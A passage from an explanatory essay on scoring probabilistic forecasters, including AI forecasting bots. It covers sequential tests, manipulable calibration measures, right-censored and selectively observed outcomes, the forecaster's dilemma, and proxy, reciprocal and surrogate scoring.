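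In FutureEval's summer 2026 comparison, the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points per question. Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so luck alone could easily produce such a gap, although this doesn't mean there is a 93.5% probability that the teams are equally good. The gap and the p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6.5 points in the professionals' favour to 6 points in the bots'. On yes-or-no questions, that range is like the bots giving the actual outcome a probability anywhere from 47% to 53% when the professionals gave it 50%.

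To detect a true gap of 0.26 points with 80% power, Metaculus would need nearly 1,200 times as many questions. The bots' improvement since the spring could also easily be luck (p = 0.784). But seasons of this kind can detect large gaps. In the second quarter of 2025, when the bots trailed by 20 points, 93 questions gave an interval from −28.6 to −11.4. The summer result rules out a gap of that size but doesn't show which team is better.

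### Watching the results come in

All these tests assume that the scorer fixes the number of outcomes in advance and tests only once. The company behind a deployed forecaster is more likely to check the results repeatedly as outcomes arrive. If two forecasters are equally good and the scorer runs a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of finding a false difference at least once is about 19%. That chance approaches 100% as the scorer keeps testing.

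Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, offer a method that stays valid however often the scorer looks. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each outcome, bets that A will score better than B. The odds are fair or unfavourable if A is no better on average. In that case the gambler's expected wealth never rises above $1, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. A scorer can therefore check after every outcome and declare A better as soon as the wealth reaches $20. The wealth is

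exp(λS − ψ(λ)V),

where S is the sum of A's advantages so far, V is a running total of their squared variation, λ is the size of the bet, and ψ(λ), roughly λ²/2, is a charge that keeps the bet from favouring the gambler. (This V is different from the one in the Diebold–Mariano test.)

The same calculation gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that every one contains the true average difference up to that point. The method assumes only that the scores are bounded, so the log score needs a floor or a different normalisation. In simulations where the better forecaster changed over time, ordinary 95% intervals missed the true difference at some point in far more than 5% of runs. The confidence sequences were wider but never missed it.

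Choe and Ramdas then compared the website FiveThirtyEight with bookmakers' odds on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The bookmakers' Brier score was better by between 0.0006 and 0.0027, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games, or four seasons. A gap in the middle of that range is what a forecaster would lose by missing the true probability by 4 percentage points in every game. That gap is meaningful because the bookmakers beat a forecaster who gave 50% every time by only about 0.009.

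They also warn about a similar-sounding test, used in some sequential methods, of the hypothesis that A is never better than B. If A is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on the other six days, a powerful test will rightly reject that hypothesis, and a careless reader may conclude that A is the better forecaster overall.

### Measuring calibration error

A scorer with only one forecaster can still measure calibration, most commonly with the expected calibration error. It resembles the calibration term of the Brier score, but the scorer usually sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and averages the absolute gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies instead of the squared gaps.

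Calibration error is biased upwards in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance, exactly seven happen only 27% of the time, and the average gap between the frequency and 70% is 11 percentage points. The measure ignores the direction of each gap, so lucky and unlucky bins don't cancel. With 100 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show an error of about 10 points. With 1,000 forecasts the error falls to about 3 points, and with 10,000 to about 1. A company that reports a calibration error of 7 points on 200 questions may therefore have a perfectly calibrated product. The scorer can check by simulating outcomes from the stated probabilities many times and seeing whether the real error is unusually large compared with the simulated ones. Using fewer bins reduces the bias, but then forecasts that are too high can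 cancel forecasts that are too low within the same bin.

The Metaculus essay *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* describes another check, which compares a forecaster's Brier score with the score its own probabilities imply. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and that probability is correct, its expected score is p(1 − p). In the earlier example, A's expected score is 0.21 and its actual score is 0.21, while B's expected score is 0.16 and its actual score is 0.22. The essay acknowledges that a forecaster can cheat this check by answering 50% to everything, because its expected and actual scores will then always be 0.25.

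Common calibration measures share this weakness. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which events have true probabilities spread between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster gives each event a slightly different probability, so without wider bins each forecast has its own bin. The observed frequency in each bin is then 0 or 1, and the measured error is at least 33 percentage points however many outcomes arrive. If a forecaster gives 50% every time, the measured error shrinks towards zero as outcomes arrive. Even a miscalibrated forecaster who always gives slightly more than 50% has a lower measured error than the honest one. For all the established measures the paper examines, replacing every forecast with the forecaster's own average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

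Wider bins reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the gaps are squared, a perfect forecaster's expected error is about Kv/n, where K is the number of bins it uses, n is the number of forecasts and v is the average of q(1 − q). A forecaster that always predicts the base rate uses only one bin, so its expected error is roughly a tenth that of an equally calibrated forecaster that uses ten.

Hartline and colleagues fix this by weighting each squared gap by the square of the bin's share of the forecasts, instead of by the share itself. Chance then contributes v/n for any number of bins, so a forecaster can't reduce that contribution by changing its reports. Their preferred version uses two bins, one on each side of a cutoff, and averages over every cutoff from 0 to 100%. Only honest reports minimise its expected value, provided the outcomes are independent and the forecaster makes all its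 forecasts before seeing any outcomes.

When outcomes arrive one at a time, a forecaster can also use later forecasts to cover up earlier bad luck. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the weather comes in three-day blocks. The first day is a coin toss, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster gives 50%, 0% and 100% as the probabilities of rain. By chance, the 50% days will not be exactly half wet, so the honest forecaster shows some calibration error.

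A dishonest forecaster also starts with 50%. If the first day is wet, it gives 50% for the second day too, knowing that day will be dry. If the first day is dry, it gives 50% for the third day instead, knowing that day will be wet. Exactly half of its 50% days are wet, so its calibration is perfect even though it hides what it knows once in every block. Their Brier scores differ from the first block, averaging 0.083 for the honest forecaster and 0.167 for the dishonest one.

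Haghtalab and colleagues found gaps of this kind in all the calibration measures they examined. To fix this, they calculate the error on a random subset of days, so that the forecaster doesn't know which mistakes to offset. An honest forecaster's error is then within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that random subsets are not always enough, because one measure designed around users' decisions also rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty.

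### Passing a calibration test with no knowledge

The dishonest forecaster in that example knew the weather, but *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become arbitrarily close to calibrated, whatever the weather turns out to be.

The forecaster must choose some of its forecasts at random. If it followed a fixed rule, an adversary controlling the weather could make it dry whenever the forecast was 50% or more and wet otherwise, and the forecasts would be badly wrong forever. In a later, simpler version of the random method, the forecaster uses only round figures such as 60% and 70%, and records how often it has rained after each. Unless the record for some figure is exactly right, there will be two neighbouring figures where it has rained too often after the lower and too rarely after the higher. If these are 60%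 and 70%, the forecaster tosses a weighted coin to choose between them. If it then rains, a forecast of 70% improves the record and one of 60% makes it worse. If it stays dry, the reverse is true. With the right weights, the expected improvement and worsening nearly cancel whether or not it rains, and the errors stay small relative to the growing number of days.

The theorem assumes that the adversary, which may know the method and all past forecasts, can't see the current coin toss before choosing the weather (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022, *Faster online calibration without randomization*). It also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome in time to correct its record, so the method doesn't help with a hundred questions that all resolve in 2040. The method also needs a long run of forecasts, because Gupta and Ramdas proved that the best general guarantee for methods of this kind is an error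 that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, plus a small allowance for rounding.

Stricter tests don't solve the problem. A scorer might check calibration separately on Mondays, after wet days, and for every other pattern a computer could look for. Lehrer showed in *Any Inspection is Manipulable* that a single forecasting scheme can pass all of these tests, although no computer could run the scheme. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) credits Alvaro Sandroni with the most general result, which covers tests of any kind, not just calibration.

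Suppose a test uses a fixed number of outcomes and passes anyone who knows the true probabilities at least 95% of the time. Treat it as a game in which nature chooses the probabilities and the forecaster chooses what to announce. A forecaster who knew nature's strategy could announce the true probabilities and pass at least 95% of the time. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a forecaster who doesn't know nature's strategy can do equally well, because some way of randomizing the announcements passes at least 95% of the time whatever nature chooses. There are tests that an ignorant forecaster can't pass, such as the one in Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), but Sandroni's result implies that no fixed number of outcomes is guaranteed to produce a verdict from them.

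### Why a comparison is harder to cheat

These theorems apply when a single forecaster is tested against a pass mark. An informed forecaster must be able to reach the mark even when events are hard to predict, which makes it low enough for an ignorant one to reach too. Comparing forecasters under a proper score, such as the Brier score, involves no pass mark. A forecaster who gives the true probabilities gets a better Brier score on average than any other, and the other can't make up the difference by choosing its forecasts at random. An ignorant forecaster can make its calibration error vanish, but it can't tell wet days from dry ones. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend testing expertise with the Brier score, which includes discrimination as well as calibration.

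A comparison only identifies the better of the forecasters who take part, so one of two ignorant forecasters can still win. It also fails if one forecaster can copy the other's forecasts. Foster and Hart show how a copier can beat a rival whose forecasts are visible. When predicting rain, for example, the copier finds every earlier day on which the rival gave the same forecast as today, and forecasts the frequency of rain on those days. In the long run, the copier matches the rival's discrimination without its calibration error, and needs no knowledge of meteorology. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that this guarantee, which holds for the Brier score, need not hold for other proper scoring rules. The simplest protection is to keep forecasts secret, as Metaculus did in its spring 2026 season by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots throughout the tournament.

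## Outcomes that come late, or are seen only in some cases

In the examples so far, every forecast had an outcome by the time it was scored. This is rare in deployment, because some events haven't had time to happen and some outcomes never reach the scorer. The forecasts that do have outcomes are rarely a random sample, so a scorer can prefer the worse forecaster even with thousands of outcomes and a strictly proper scoring rule.

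### Questions that can only resolve yes

Suppose a scorer opens 1,000 questions on 1 January, each about whether some event will happen within the year. Each event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the twelve months. By the end of June, about 100 of the events have happened, and their questions have resolved yes. None of the questions has resolved no, because the other events could still happen before the year ends.

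| Forecast on every question | Brier score at the end of June (100 yes, 0 no) | Brier score at the end of the year (200 yes, 800 no) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.65 |

In June, the calibrated forecaster scores very badly, and a forecaster who answers 90% to every question scores almost perfectly. Counting the 900 open questions as no doesn't solve the problem, because a forecast of 10% would then appear to be best, scoring 0.09 against 0.10 for the calibrated forecast of 20%.

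The bias is smaller but persists on a platform that opens questions continuously. If the platform has opened questions like these at a steady rate for 18 months, a third of the resolved ones will have resolved yes. After five years, the share is still 22%.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, measured the effect on Metaculus. Of 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved by August 2024, 35 had scheduled dates still in the future. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 questions, 1.7% of the total, raised the rate at which events happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus adjusts for this in its public track record.

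The same bias can affect judgements about AI forecasts. The 5% forecast that AI would solve a Millennium Problem counted against its forecasters as soon as AI solved one, but a low forecast for a breakthrough that hasn't happened can't count in their favour until the deadline passes. A tally made before the year ends will therefore exaggerate how far forecasters underestimated progress that year.

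Lehmann's remedy is to include a question only if its scheduled date has passed, regardless of when it resolved. In June, the scorer would have to set aside all 1,000 questions, including the 100 with known outcomes. The wait can last decades. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake probabilities for California, including a less than 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 in the area where the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes reached 7.1. Nobody can score the full set of forecasts until 2038, although this one already looks like a failure.

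Scorers can wait less if forecasters give probabilities for several dates. Suppose the calibrated forecaster had also given each event a 10% chance of happening by the end of June. The scorer could then score all 1,000 questions at that date, 100 as yes and 900 as no, and the forecaster would get 0.09. A forecaster who spread its 90% evenly over the year would have given 45% by the end of June and would get 0.21, so the better forecaster would now lead six months before the year ends.

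### Scoring the time until an event

Many forecasts predict when something will happen, such as a machine failing or a river flooding. If a machine still works when the record ends after four months, the scorer knows only that its failure time is more than four months. Statisticians call such a time right-censored, because it lies to the right of the cut-off on a timeline. A scorer who discards this partial information favours forecasters who expect early failures.

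Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show this with 10,000 simulated products. One forecaster makes the best possible use of the most detailed information available. A second, pessimistic forecaster has the same information but predicts failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. On those products alone, the pessimist scores better, with a CRPS of 0.24 months compared with 0.32 for the first forecaster.

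The correction is to cut off the forecast in the same way as the data:

1. Choose a horizon τ, such as six months, for every product.
2. Keep the forecast's probabilities of failure by each date up to τ, and merge everything later into a single possibility, "after τ".
3. Record each outcome as a failure time up to τ, or as "after τ".
4. Apply a proper scoring rule to the shortened forecast and outcome.

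For the CRPS, this means adding up the Brier scores only up to the horizon τ. The scorer knows whether the product had failed by each of those dates, so no information is missing. With a six-month horizon, the better forecaster scores 0.23 and the pessimist 0.28.

A similar rule, the survival-CRPS, doesn't work. It scores the whole forecast if the event happens before the horizon and the shortened forecast otherwise. If the product fails before the horizon, a forecast that spreads its remaining probability far beyond the horizon gets a larger penalty than one that keeps it just after. If the product fails later, the two get the same score. A forecaster can therefore gain by predicting that late failures will come sooner than it believes. With a two-month horizon, the pessimist again gets the better score.

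Taggart and colleagues also prove that no scoring method of this kind works for a forecast of the mean. Suppose one forecaster says a part has a 90% chance of failing in month 1 and a 10% chance of failing in month 20, while another says the same but with month 50 instead of month 20. Their mean failure times are 2.9 and 5.9 months, but a twelve-month record can't distinguish the two forecasts. Medians and other percentiles don't have this problem.

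The three researchers work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where censoring is routine. They compared two systems that forecast when rivers in the Nepean–Hawkesbury catchment would first reach flood levels, up to seven days ahead. In over 81% of cases, the river didn't reach even the minor flood level within the seven days. Using all the cases, one system was better, with an average score of 3.29 hours against 3.74.

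### Weighting by the chance of being observed

In medical studies, patients are usually followed for different lengths of time, because they join at different times and some move away. In 1999 Erika Graf and colleagues proposed a weighted Brier score for such records.

Imagine 1,000 patients who each have a 20% chance of relapse within two years, split evenly between the years. After the first year, half of the patients who haven't relapsed leave the study for unrelated reasons. The doctors see all 100 relapses from the first year, but only 50 of the 100 from the second, and they see 400 patients finish the second year without a relapse. Among the 550 patients with known outcomes, 27% relapsed, so a forecast of 27% scores better on them than the correct forecast of 20%.

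A patient in the second year had only a 50% chance of still being observed, so the scorer gives double weight to each second-year relapse and each patient who finished without a relapse. The weighted totals are 100 + 2 × 50 = 200 relapses and 2 × 400 = 800 patients without one, which restores the true relapse rate of 20%.

In general, let G(u) be the probability that a patient is still under observation at time u. To score a forecast of whether an event will happen by time t, the scorer multiplies each patient's Brier score by

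- 1/G(T) if the event happened at a time T no later than t,
- 1/G(t) if the patient reached t without the event, and
- 0 if observation ended before t without the event.

The scorer then adds up the results and divides by the total number of patients. An event at time T has probability G(T) of being recorded, so weighting it by 1/G(T) makes its expected contribution the same as if the record were complete.

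This works if patients' reasons for leaving are unrelated to their risk, once the scorer has accounted for their recorded characteristics. If the sickest patients leave because they are too ill to travel, and the record doesn't show how ill they were, the patients who remain don't represent them. Standard software often estimates a single G for all patients, which assumes that leaving is unrelated even to the recorded characteristics. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) describes simulations in which that assumption fails and a wrong forecast gets a better Brier score than the correct one.

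The method also requires G(t) to be above zero. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, had a problem with this requirement when predicting how long customers would keep subscribing to KKBox, a music streaming service. Their data ended on 29 January 2017, so for a customer who joined three months earlier, the only one-year outcome the data could contain was that the customer had left. A model that can infer the joining date can therefore score well by forecasting that every recent customer will leave. One model, trained without the customers whose records were too short, overestimated departures but still got a better weighted score at long horizons than a model designed for censored data. Kvamme and Borgan's alternative, much like Lehmann's, is to score one-year forecasts only for customers who joined at least a year before the data ended, whether or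 not they left.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, shorten the forecast at each cut-off the patient might have had, then average the scores. With the log score, a patient who relapses at time t contributes the log of the probability density the forecast gave to t, and a patient who leaves at time c without a relapse contributes ln(1 − F(c)), where F(c) is the stated probability of a relapse by time c. The scorer doesn't need to estimate G for the log score, but does for their versions of the Brier score and CRPS, and must use the same estimate for every forecaster. Some older rules recalculate the adjustment from each forecast, and in some of the simulations these rules ranked the true distribution last of five.

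No correction works beyond the longest period of observation. A scorer with two years of records can't check a five-year probability without assuming something about the last three years.

### Biopsies never done and loans never granted

Sometimes waiting longer won't reveal the outcome. A biopsy result exists only for patients whose doctors order one, and a default can occur only on a loan that a bank grants. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is a recorded outcome.

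Suppose a model predicts a 20% chance of cancer for each of 1,000 patients, and 200 of them have it. Doctors can feel a lump in 200 of the 1,000 patients, but the model's inputs don't include the lumps.

| | Patients | With cancer | Sent to biopsy | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lump | 200 | 120 | 180 | 108 |
| No lump | 800 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 260 | 116 |

Biopsies find cancer in 116 of 260 patients, or 45%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it appears to underestimate the risk by more than half.

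If the hospital recorded the lumps, the scorer can correct this with weights. Doctors sent 90% of patients with a lump to biopsy and 10% of the others, so each cancer found counts as 1/0.9 in the first group and 1/0.1 in the second. That gives the correct total of 120 + 80 = 200 cancers. If nobody recorded the lumps, the scorer knows only that 26% of the patients had a biopsy, so every result gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 45%.

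The correction assumes that the record contains everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of patient had some chance of a biopsy. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses both assumptions to obtain exact answers. Without these assumptions, the data may only narrow the answer to a range. In the example, the 740 patients without a biopsy might all be healthy or all have cancer, so the true rate could be anywhere from 11.6% to 85.6%.

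A model's calibration can be measured correctly even when outcomes are seen only in some cases. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a calibrated model whose area under the curve was 0.84. When the chance of seeing an outcome depended only on the information the model used, the model still looked calibrated, but its area under the curve appeared to be 0.68 if most of the observed cases were hard to predict and 0.91 if most were easy. When selection depended on the outcome itself, the area under the curve stayed at 0.84 but the calibration plot was wrong.

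Even a large medical study may describe only the patients whom doctors selected. *External Validation of the Prostate Biopsy Collaborative Group Risk Calculator* tested two calculators on 5,841 Swedish men, all of whom had raised levels of a protein linked to prostate cancer and had undergone a biopsy. The biopsies found significant cancer in 18% of the men, while the calculators' median forecasts were 3.3% and 20%. These results are much weaker evidence of how well the calculators work for men with normal levels.

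Lenders can measure the bias directly by approving some applications at random, if they are willing to pay for the extra bad loans. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied small loans made in Spain by the company Monedo. Of the loans Monedo approved in the normal way, 39% went bad, meaning the borrower fell at least three months behind. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of those went bad. Testing a model only on normally approved loans gave an area under the curve that was off by about 0.12, and reweighting those loans didn't help.

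Filling in the missing outcomes did help. Kozodoi and colleagues took default probabilities for rejected applicants from an earlier model, drew random outcomes from them many times, and averaged the resulting scores. This reduced the error in the area under the curve to about 0.01. The method's accuracy depends on the probabilities it starts from, and these must not come from the model under test. That model would look calibrated on the rejected applicants because their outcomes were drawn from its own probabilities.

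*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies a setting where treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes a patient's neurological recovery. For uncertain cases, doctors estimate what would have happened. This is better than ignoring those patients, but the doctors may share the beliefs that led to the treatment decisions.

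Acting on a deployed model's predictions can also prevent the outcomes needed to score it from being observed. Corbin and colleagues considered models that warn doctors when a laboratory test has a predictable result, so that the doctors can skip it. If doctors follow the advice, outcomes are observed mainly for the cases that are harder to predict. In simulations based on Stanford hospital records, this lowered the apparent area under the curve by up to 20%, although the models were no worse. They propose withholding a random share of the warnings, say 5%, and giving each of those cases a weight of 20. The hospital then knows the selection probabilities exactly, because it chose them. The drawbacks are some unnecessary tests, and noisier estimates if the hospital withholds very few warnings.

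### Judging forecasts only after disasters

People often create a selection problem by examining forecasts only after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, six scientists and an official were tried for failing to warn the public and convicted of manslaughter. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to introduce a general problem: if forecasts are judged only when a disaster follows, the best strategy is always to predict one.

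Take a town with a 1% chance of flooding each day. Over 10,000 days it has 100 floods.

| Forecast every day | Brier score, all days | Brier score, flood days only | Brier score, flood days and one in 50 dry days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.329 |
| 34% | 0.119 | 0.436 | 0.223 |
| 90% | 0.802 | 0.010 | 0.542 |

Scoring only the flood days gives the same absurd result as scoring the 1,000 questions in June, but waiting won't correct it. Scoring some of the dry days isn't enough either. If the public notices every flood but only one dry day in 50, a forecaster gets the best score by reporting 34%.

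That figure comes from a general formula. If the scorer gives weight w₁ to days when the event happens and w₀ to days when it doesn't, a forecaster with belief q should report

w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

This equals q only when the weights are equal (or q is 0 or 1). A proper scoring rule therefore becomes improper whenever the weight depends on the outcome.

Lerch and colleagues found the same problem with forecasts of quantities. They compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who had the same information but shifted every forecast upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster's CRPS was 0.46 and the extremist's was 2.05 (lower is better). On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96. The problem is worst when events are hard to predict, and with good enough information the ideal forecaster scored better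 even on the extreme cases.

The scorer can safely select cases by forecast instead. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping similar forecasts and averaging their outcomes, for example by finding how often floods followed forecasts of about 30%. The scorer can also choose the important thresholds in advance and score them every day. For a river, this could mean adding up the Brier scores for exceeding 5 metres, 6 metres and so on, and ignoring the lower levels. This is the CRPS with weights on the thresholds. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster ranked first again under this score.

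### Feedback on an old model

Suppose a company replaces its forecasting model every three months and asks each version questions with a one-year deadline. Version 1 is in use from January to March. Its record is complete at the end of the following March, when version 6 replaces version 5. The company therefore gets a fair score for version 1 a year after its customers stopped using it.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes waiting for questions to resolve as the gold standard, but impractical for evaluating models rapidly. Developers can instead use backtests, or scores that can be computed before outcomes are known. Those who wait should record which version of the model made each forecast. Otherwise the average score will mix several versions and may not describe any of them.

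Old outcomes can still help train a new model, since they show what happened whichever version made the forecast. But training on every question that has resolved so far introduces the early-resolution bias. On the platform that had been running for 18 months, it would push forecasts for the 20% events towards 33%. Choosing questions by their scheduled dates avoids this bias, but leaves out the most recent questions.

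Conditions may also change before the outcomes arrive. A bank that grants three-year loans has to wait until December 2026 for complete results on people who borrowed in December 2023. If the chance of default among similar applicants has since risen from 4% to 6%, a model that still gives 4% will look well calibrated on those results. The bank can check for a change earlier by comparing the share of 2023 borrowers who defaulted within six months with the same share for recent borrowers. This would reveal a rise in early defaults two and a half years before the recent loans have complete results, but not whether later defaults will rise as well.

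## Scoring a forecast before its outcome is known

A proxy score compares a forecast with something available today, such as a market price, another forecaster's answer or the same model's answer to a related question. A company can use one to choose between two versions of its model before outcomes are known. A proxy score is useful if it ranks forecasters in the same order as their eventual scores would.

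### Market prices in place of outcomes

Suppose people are betting on an event in a prediction market, and the price implies a probability m. The scorer can put m where the outcome would go in the Brier score, so that a forecast of p scores (p − m)². If the event's true probability is q and the price equals q on average, the expected score is

(p − q)² + Var(m),

where Var(m) is the variance of the price. With real outcomes, the second term is q(1 − q) instead. Neither version of that term depends on the forecast, so both scores favour the same forecaster by the same margin. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, prove that this version of the Brier score is strictly proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true probability.

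A good market price is also much less noisy than an outcome. Telling a correct forecast of 70% from a rival forecast of 80% took about 660 outcomes. With market prices that have no bias and independent errors of about 5 percentage points, eight questions are enough. This makes prices attractive to train on instead of outcomes, as Levy (2025) did in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*.

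If the market price is biased, scoring more questions doesn't help. When the true probability is 70% but the price averages 76%, a forecast of 80% scores better than a forecast of 70%, because 80% is closer to 76%.

Even a perfectly calibrated market can be a biased proxy. If traders can't tell events with a 90% chance from an equal number with a 10% chance, they might price them all at 50%. Half of the events would happen, so the market would be calibrated.

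| Forecaster | Score against the price | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 90% and 10% correctly | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Gives 50% to everything | 0 | 0.25 |

The proxy score ranks the ignorant forecaster first, so it can't identify a forecaster who knows more than the market, which is the kind a buyer most wants to find.

The proof also assumes that forecasters don't see the price. A system that copies the price gets a perfect score of 0. GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench tracked the market prices almost exactly, so it would have scored very well by this measure.

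Where there is no market, the scorer can combine many people's forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues made the average forecast x more extreme with the formula x² / (x² + (1 − x)²), which turns 70% into 84%. This helps because a simple average is too cautious when each person has only part of the available information, as is usually the case. They tested the method on 98 questions and 426 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community. When there were few questions to score, proxy scores, which use the adjusted average in place of the outcome, predicted forecasters' accuracy on other questions almost as well as Brier scores based on actual outcomes did.

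A proxy of this kind may be especially useful for rare events, where scoring forecasts takes thousands of outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) cites an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events. In that experiment, people's forecasts were more accurate with proxy scoring than with no scoring, and about as accurate as with Brier scoring.

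### Forecasters who score each other

Many important questions have no market and no trusted panel of experts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to score forecasts on such questions. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person's score is the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. If I expect the other team to research the question carefully and answer honestly, my best prediction of their median is usually my own best estimate of the truth.

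But low-effort answers can be just as stable as careful ones. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. Only the 500 million answer remains stable if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling.

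Scoring by agreement also discourages people from using what only they know. In Lehmann's example, an online game rewards two players for labelling a picture with the same word. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player is more likely to write that. Large teams that share information reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

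Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on real outcomes, a second for prizes based on agreement with a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a prize draw that ignored accuracy. Their median errors, on a standardised scale where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. On a second measure, covering the full range of outcomes each person thought possible, the group scored on outcomes did slightly but significantly better than the group scored on agreement.

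Lehmann points out that the superforecasters on the panel were competing on real outcomes, and that participants probably trusted the panel's judgement more than their own. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using trusted experts as a proxy, but weaker evidence for letting two groups of equals score each other.

A second study did use two such groups, each with about a dozen proven forecasters. In August 2020 they estimated how many American lives 13 COVID-19 policies would save that year. The two groups ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 without new policies was too low, at 280,000, when almost 379,000 people died. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

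Scoring people by agreement can also make them less honest than not scoring them. Peer prediction, an older family of methods, pays people according to how well their reports predict someone else's. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, which Lehmann describes, online workers played a simple version many times and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth. Workers paid a flat fee were more honest. The game made collusion unusually easy, and honest reporting took no effort, so peer prediction might compare better on difficult forecasts.

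Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for questions whose answers nobody can verify and concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend using them yet. Many experimenters told participants only that honesty would maximise their reward, without explaining the formula. That assurance made people more honest, but a developer can infer little from this about training a model, where the formula itself determines what the model learns.

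### Correcting for a peer's mistakes

Surrogate scoring treats a peer's answer as an unreliable report of the outcome and corrects for its errors. Suppose the peer answers yes or no. Let e₁ be the chance that it answers no when the event happens, and e₀ the chance that it answers yes when the event doesn't. If a forecast would have a Brier score of B₁ when the event happens and B₀ when it doesn't, its surrogate score is

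((1 − e₀)B₁ − e₁B₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the peer answers yes, and

((1 − e₁)B₀ − e₀B₁) / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the peer answers no.

For a forecast of 70%, B₁ is 0.09 and B₀ is 0.49. If the peer is wrong 20% of the time in either direction, the surrogate score is −0.043 after a yes and 0.623 after a no. When the event happens, the peer answers yes 80% of the time, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, which is the true Brier score. When the event doesn't happen, the same calculation with the weights swapped gives 0.49. But the correction makes the score noisier, so with this peer the scorer would need about 2,050 questions instead of 660 to tell the 70% forecast from the 80% one.

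*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) shows how to estimate peers' error rates from their reports. In the simplest case, two independent peers who are each wrong 20% of the time will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions, so the scorer can calculate the error rate from how often they agree. Peers who are wrong 80% of the time would agree just as often, so the scorer must also know which outcome is more common. On 14 sets of human forecasts, the resulting scores reflected true accuracy better than those from earlier methods that also didn't use outcomes.

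*Replication Markets* (2020) reports using surrogate scoring in practice, on forecasts of whether scientific findings would hold up if someone repeated the study. Without the results of those repeat studies, the organisers couldn't establish whether they had identified the best forecasters.

A self-resolving market uses a later forecast as the target. In the version by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. If the final forecast is r, a forecaster who moved the market from s to p receives

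r ln(p/s) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − s)).

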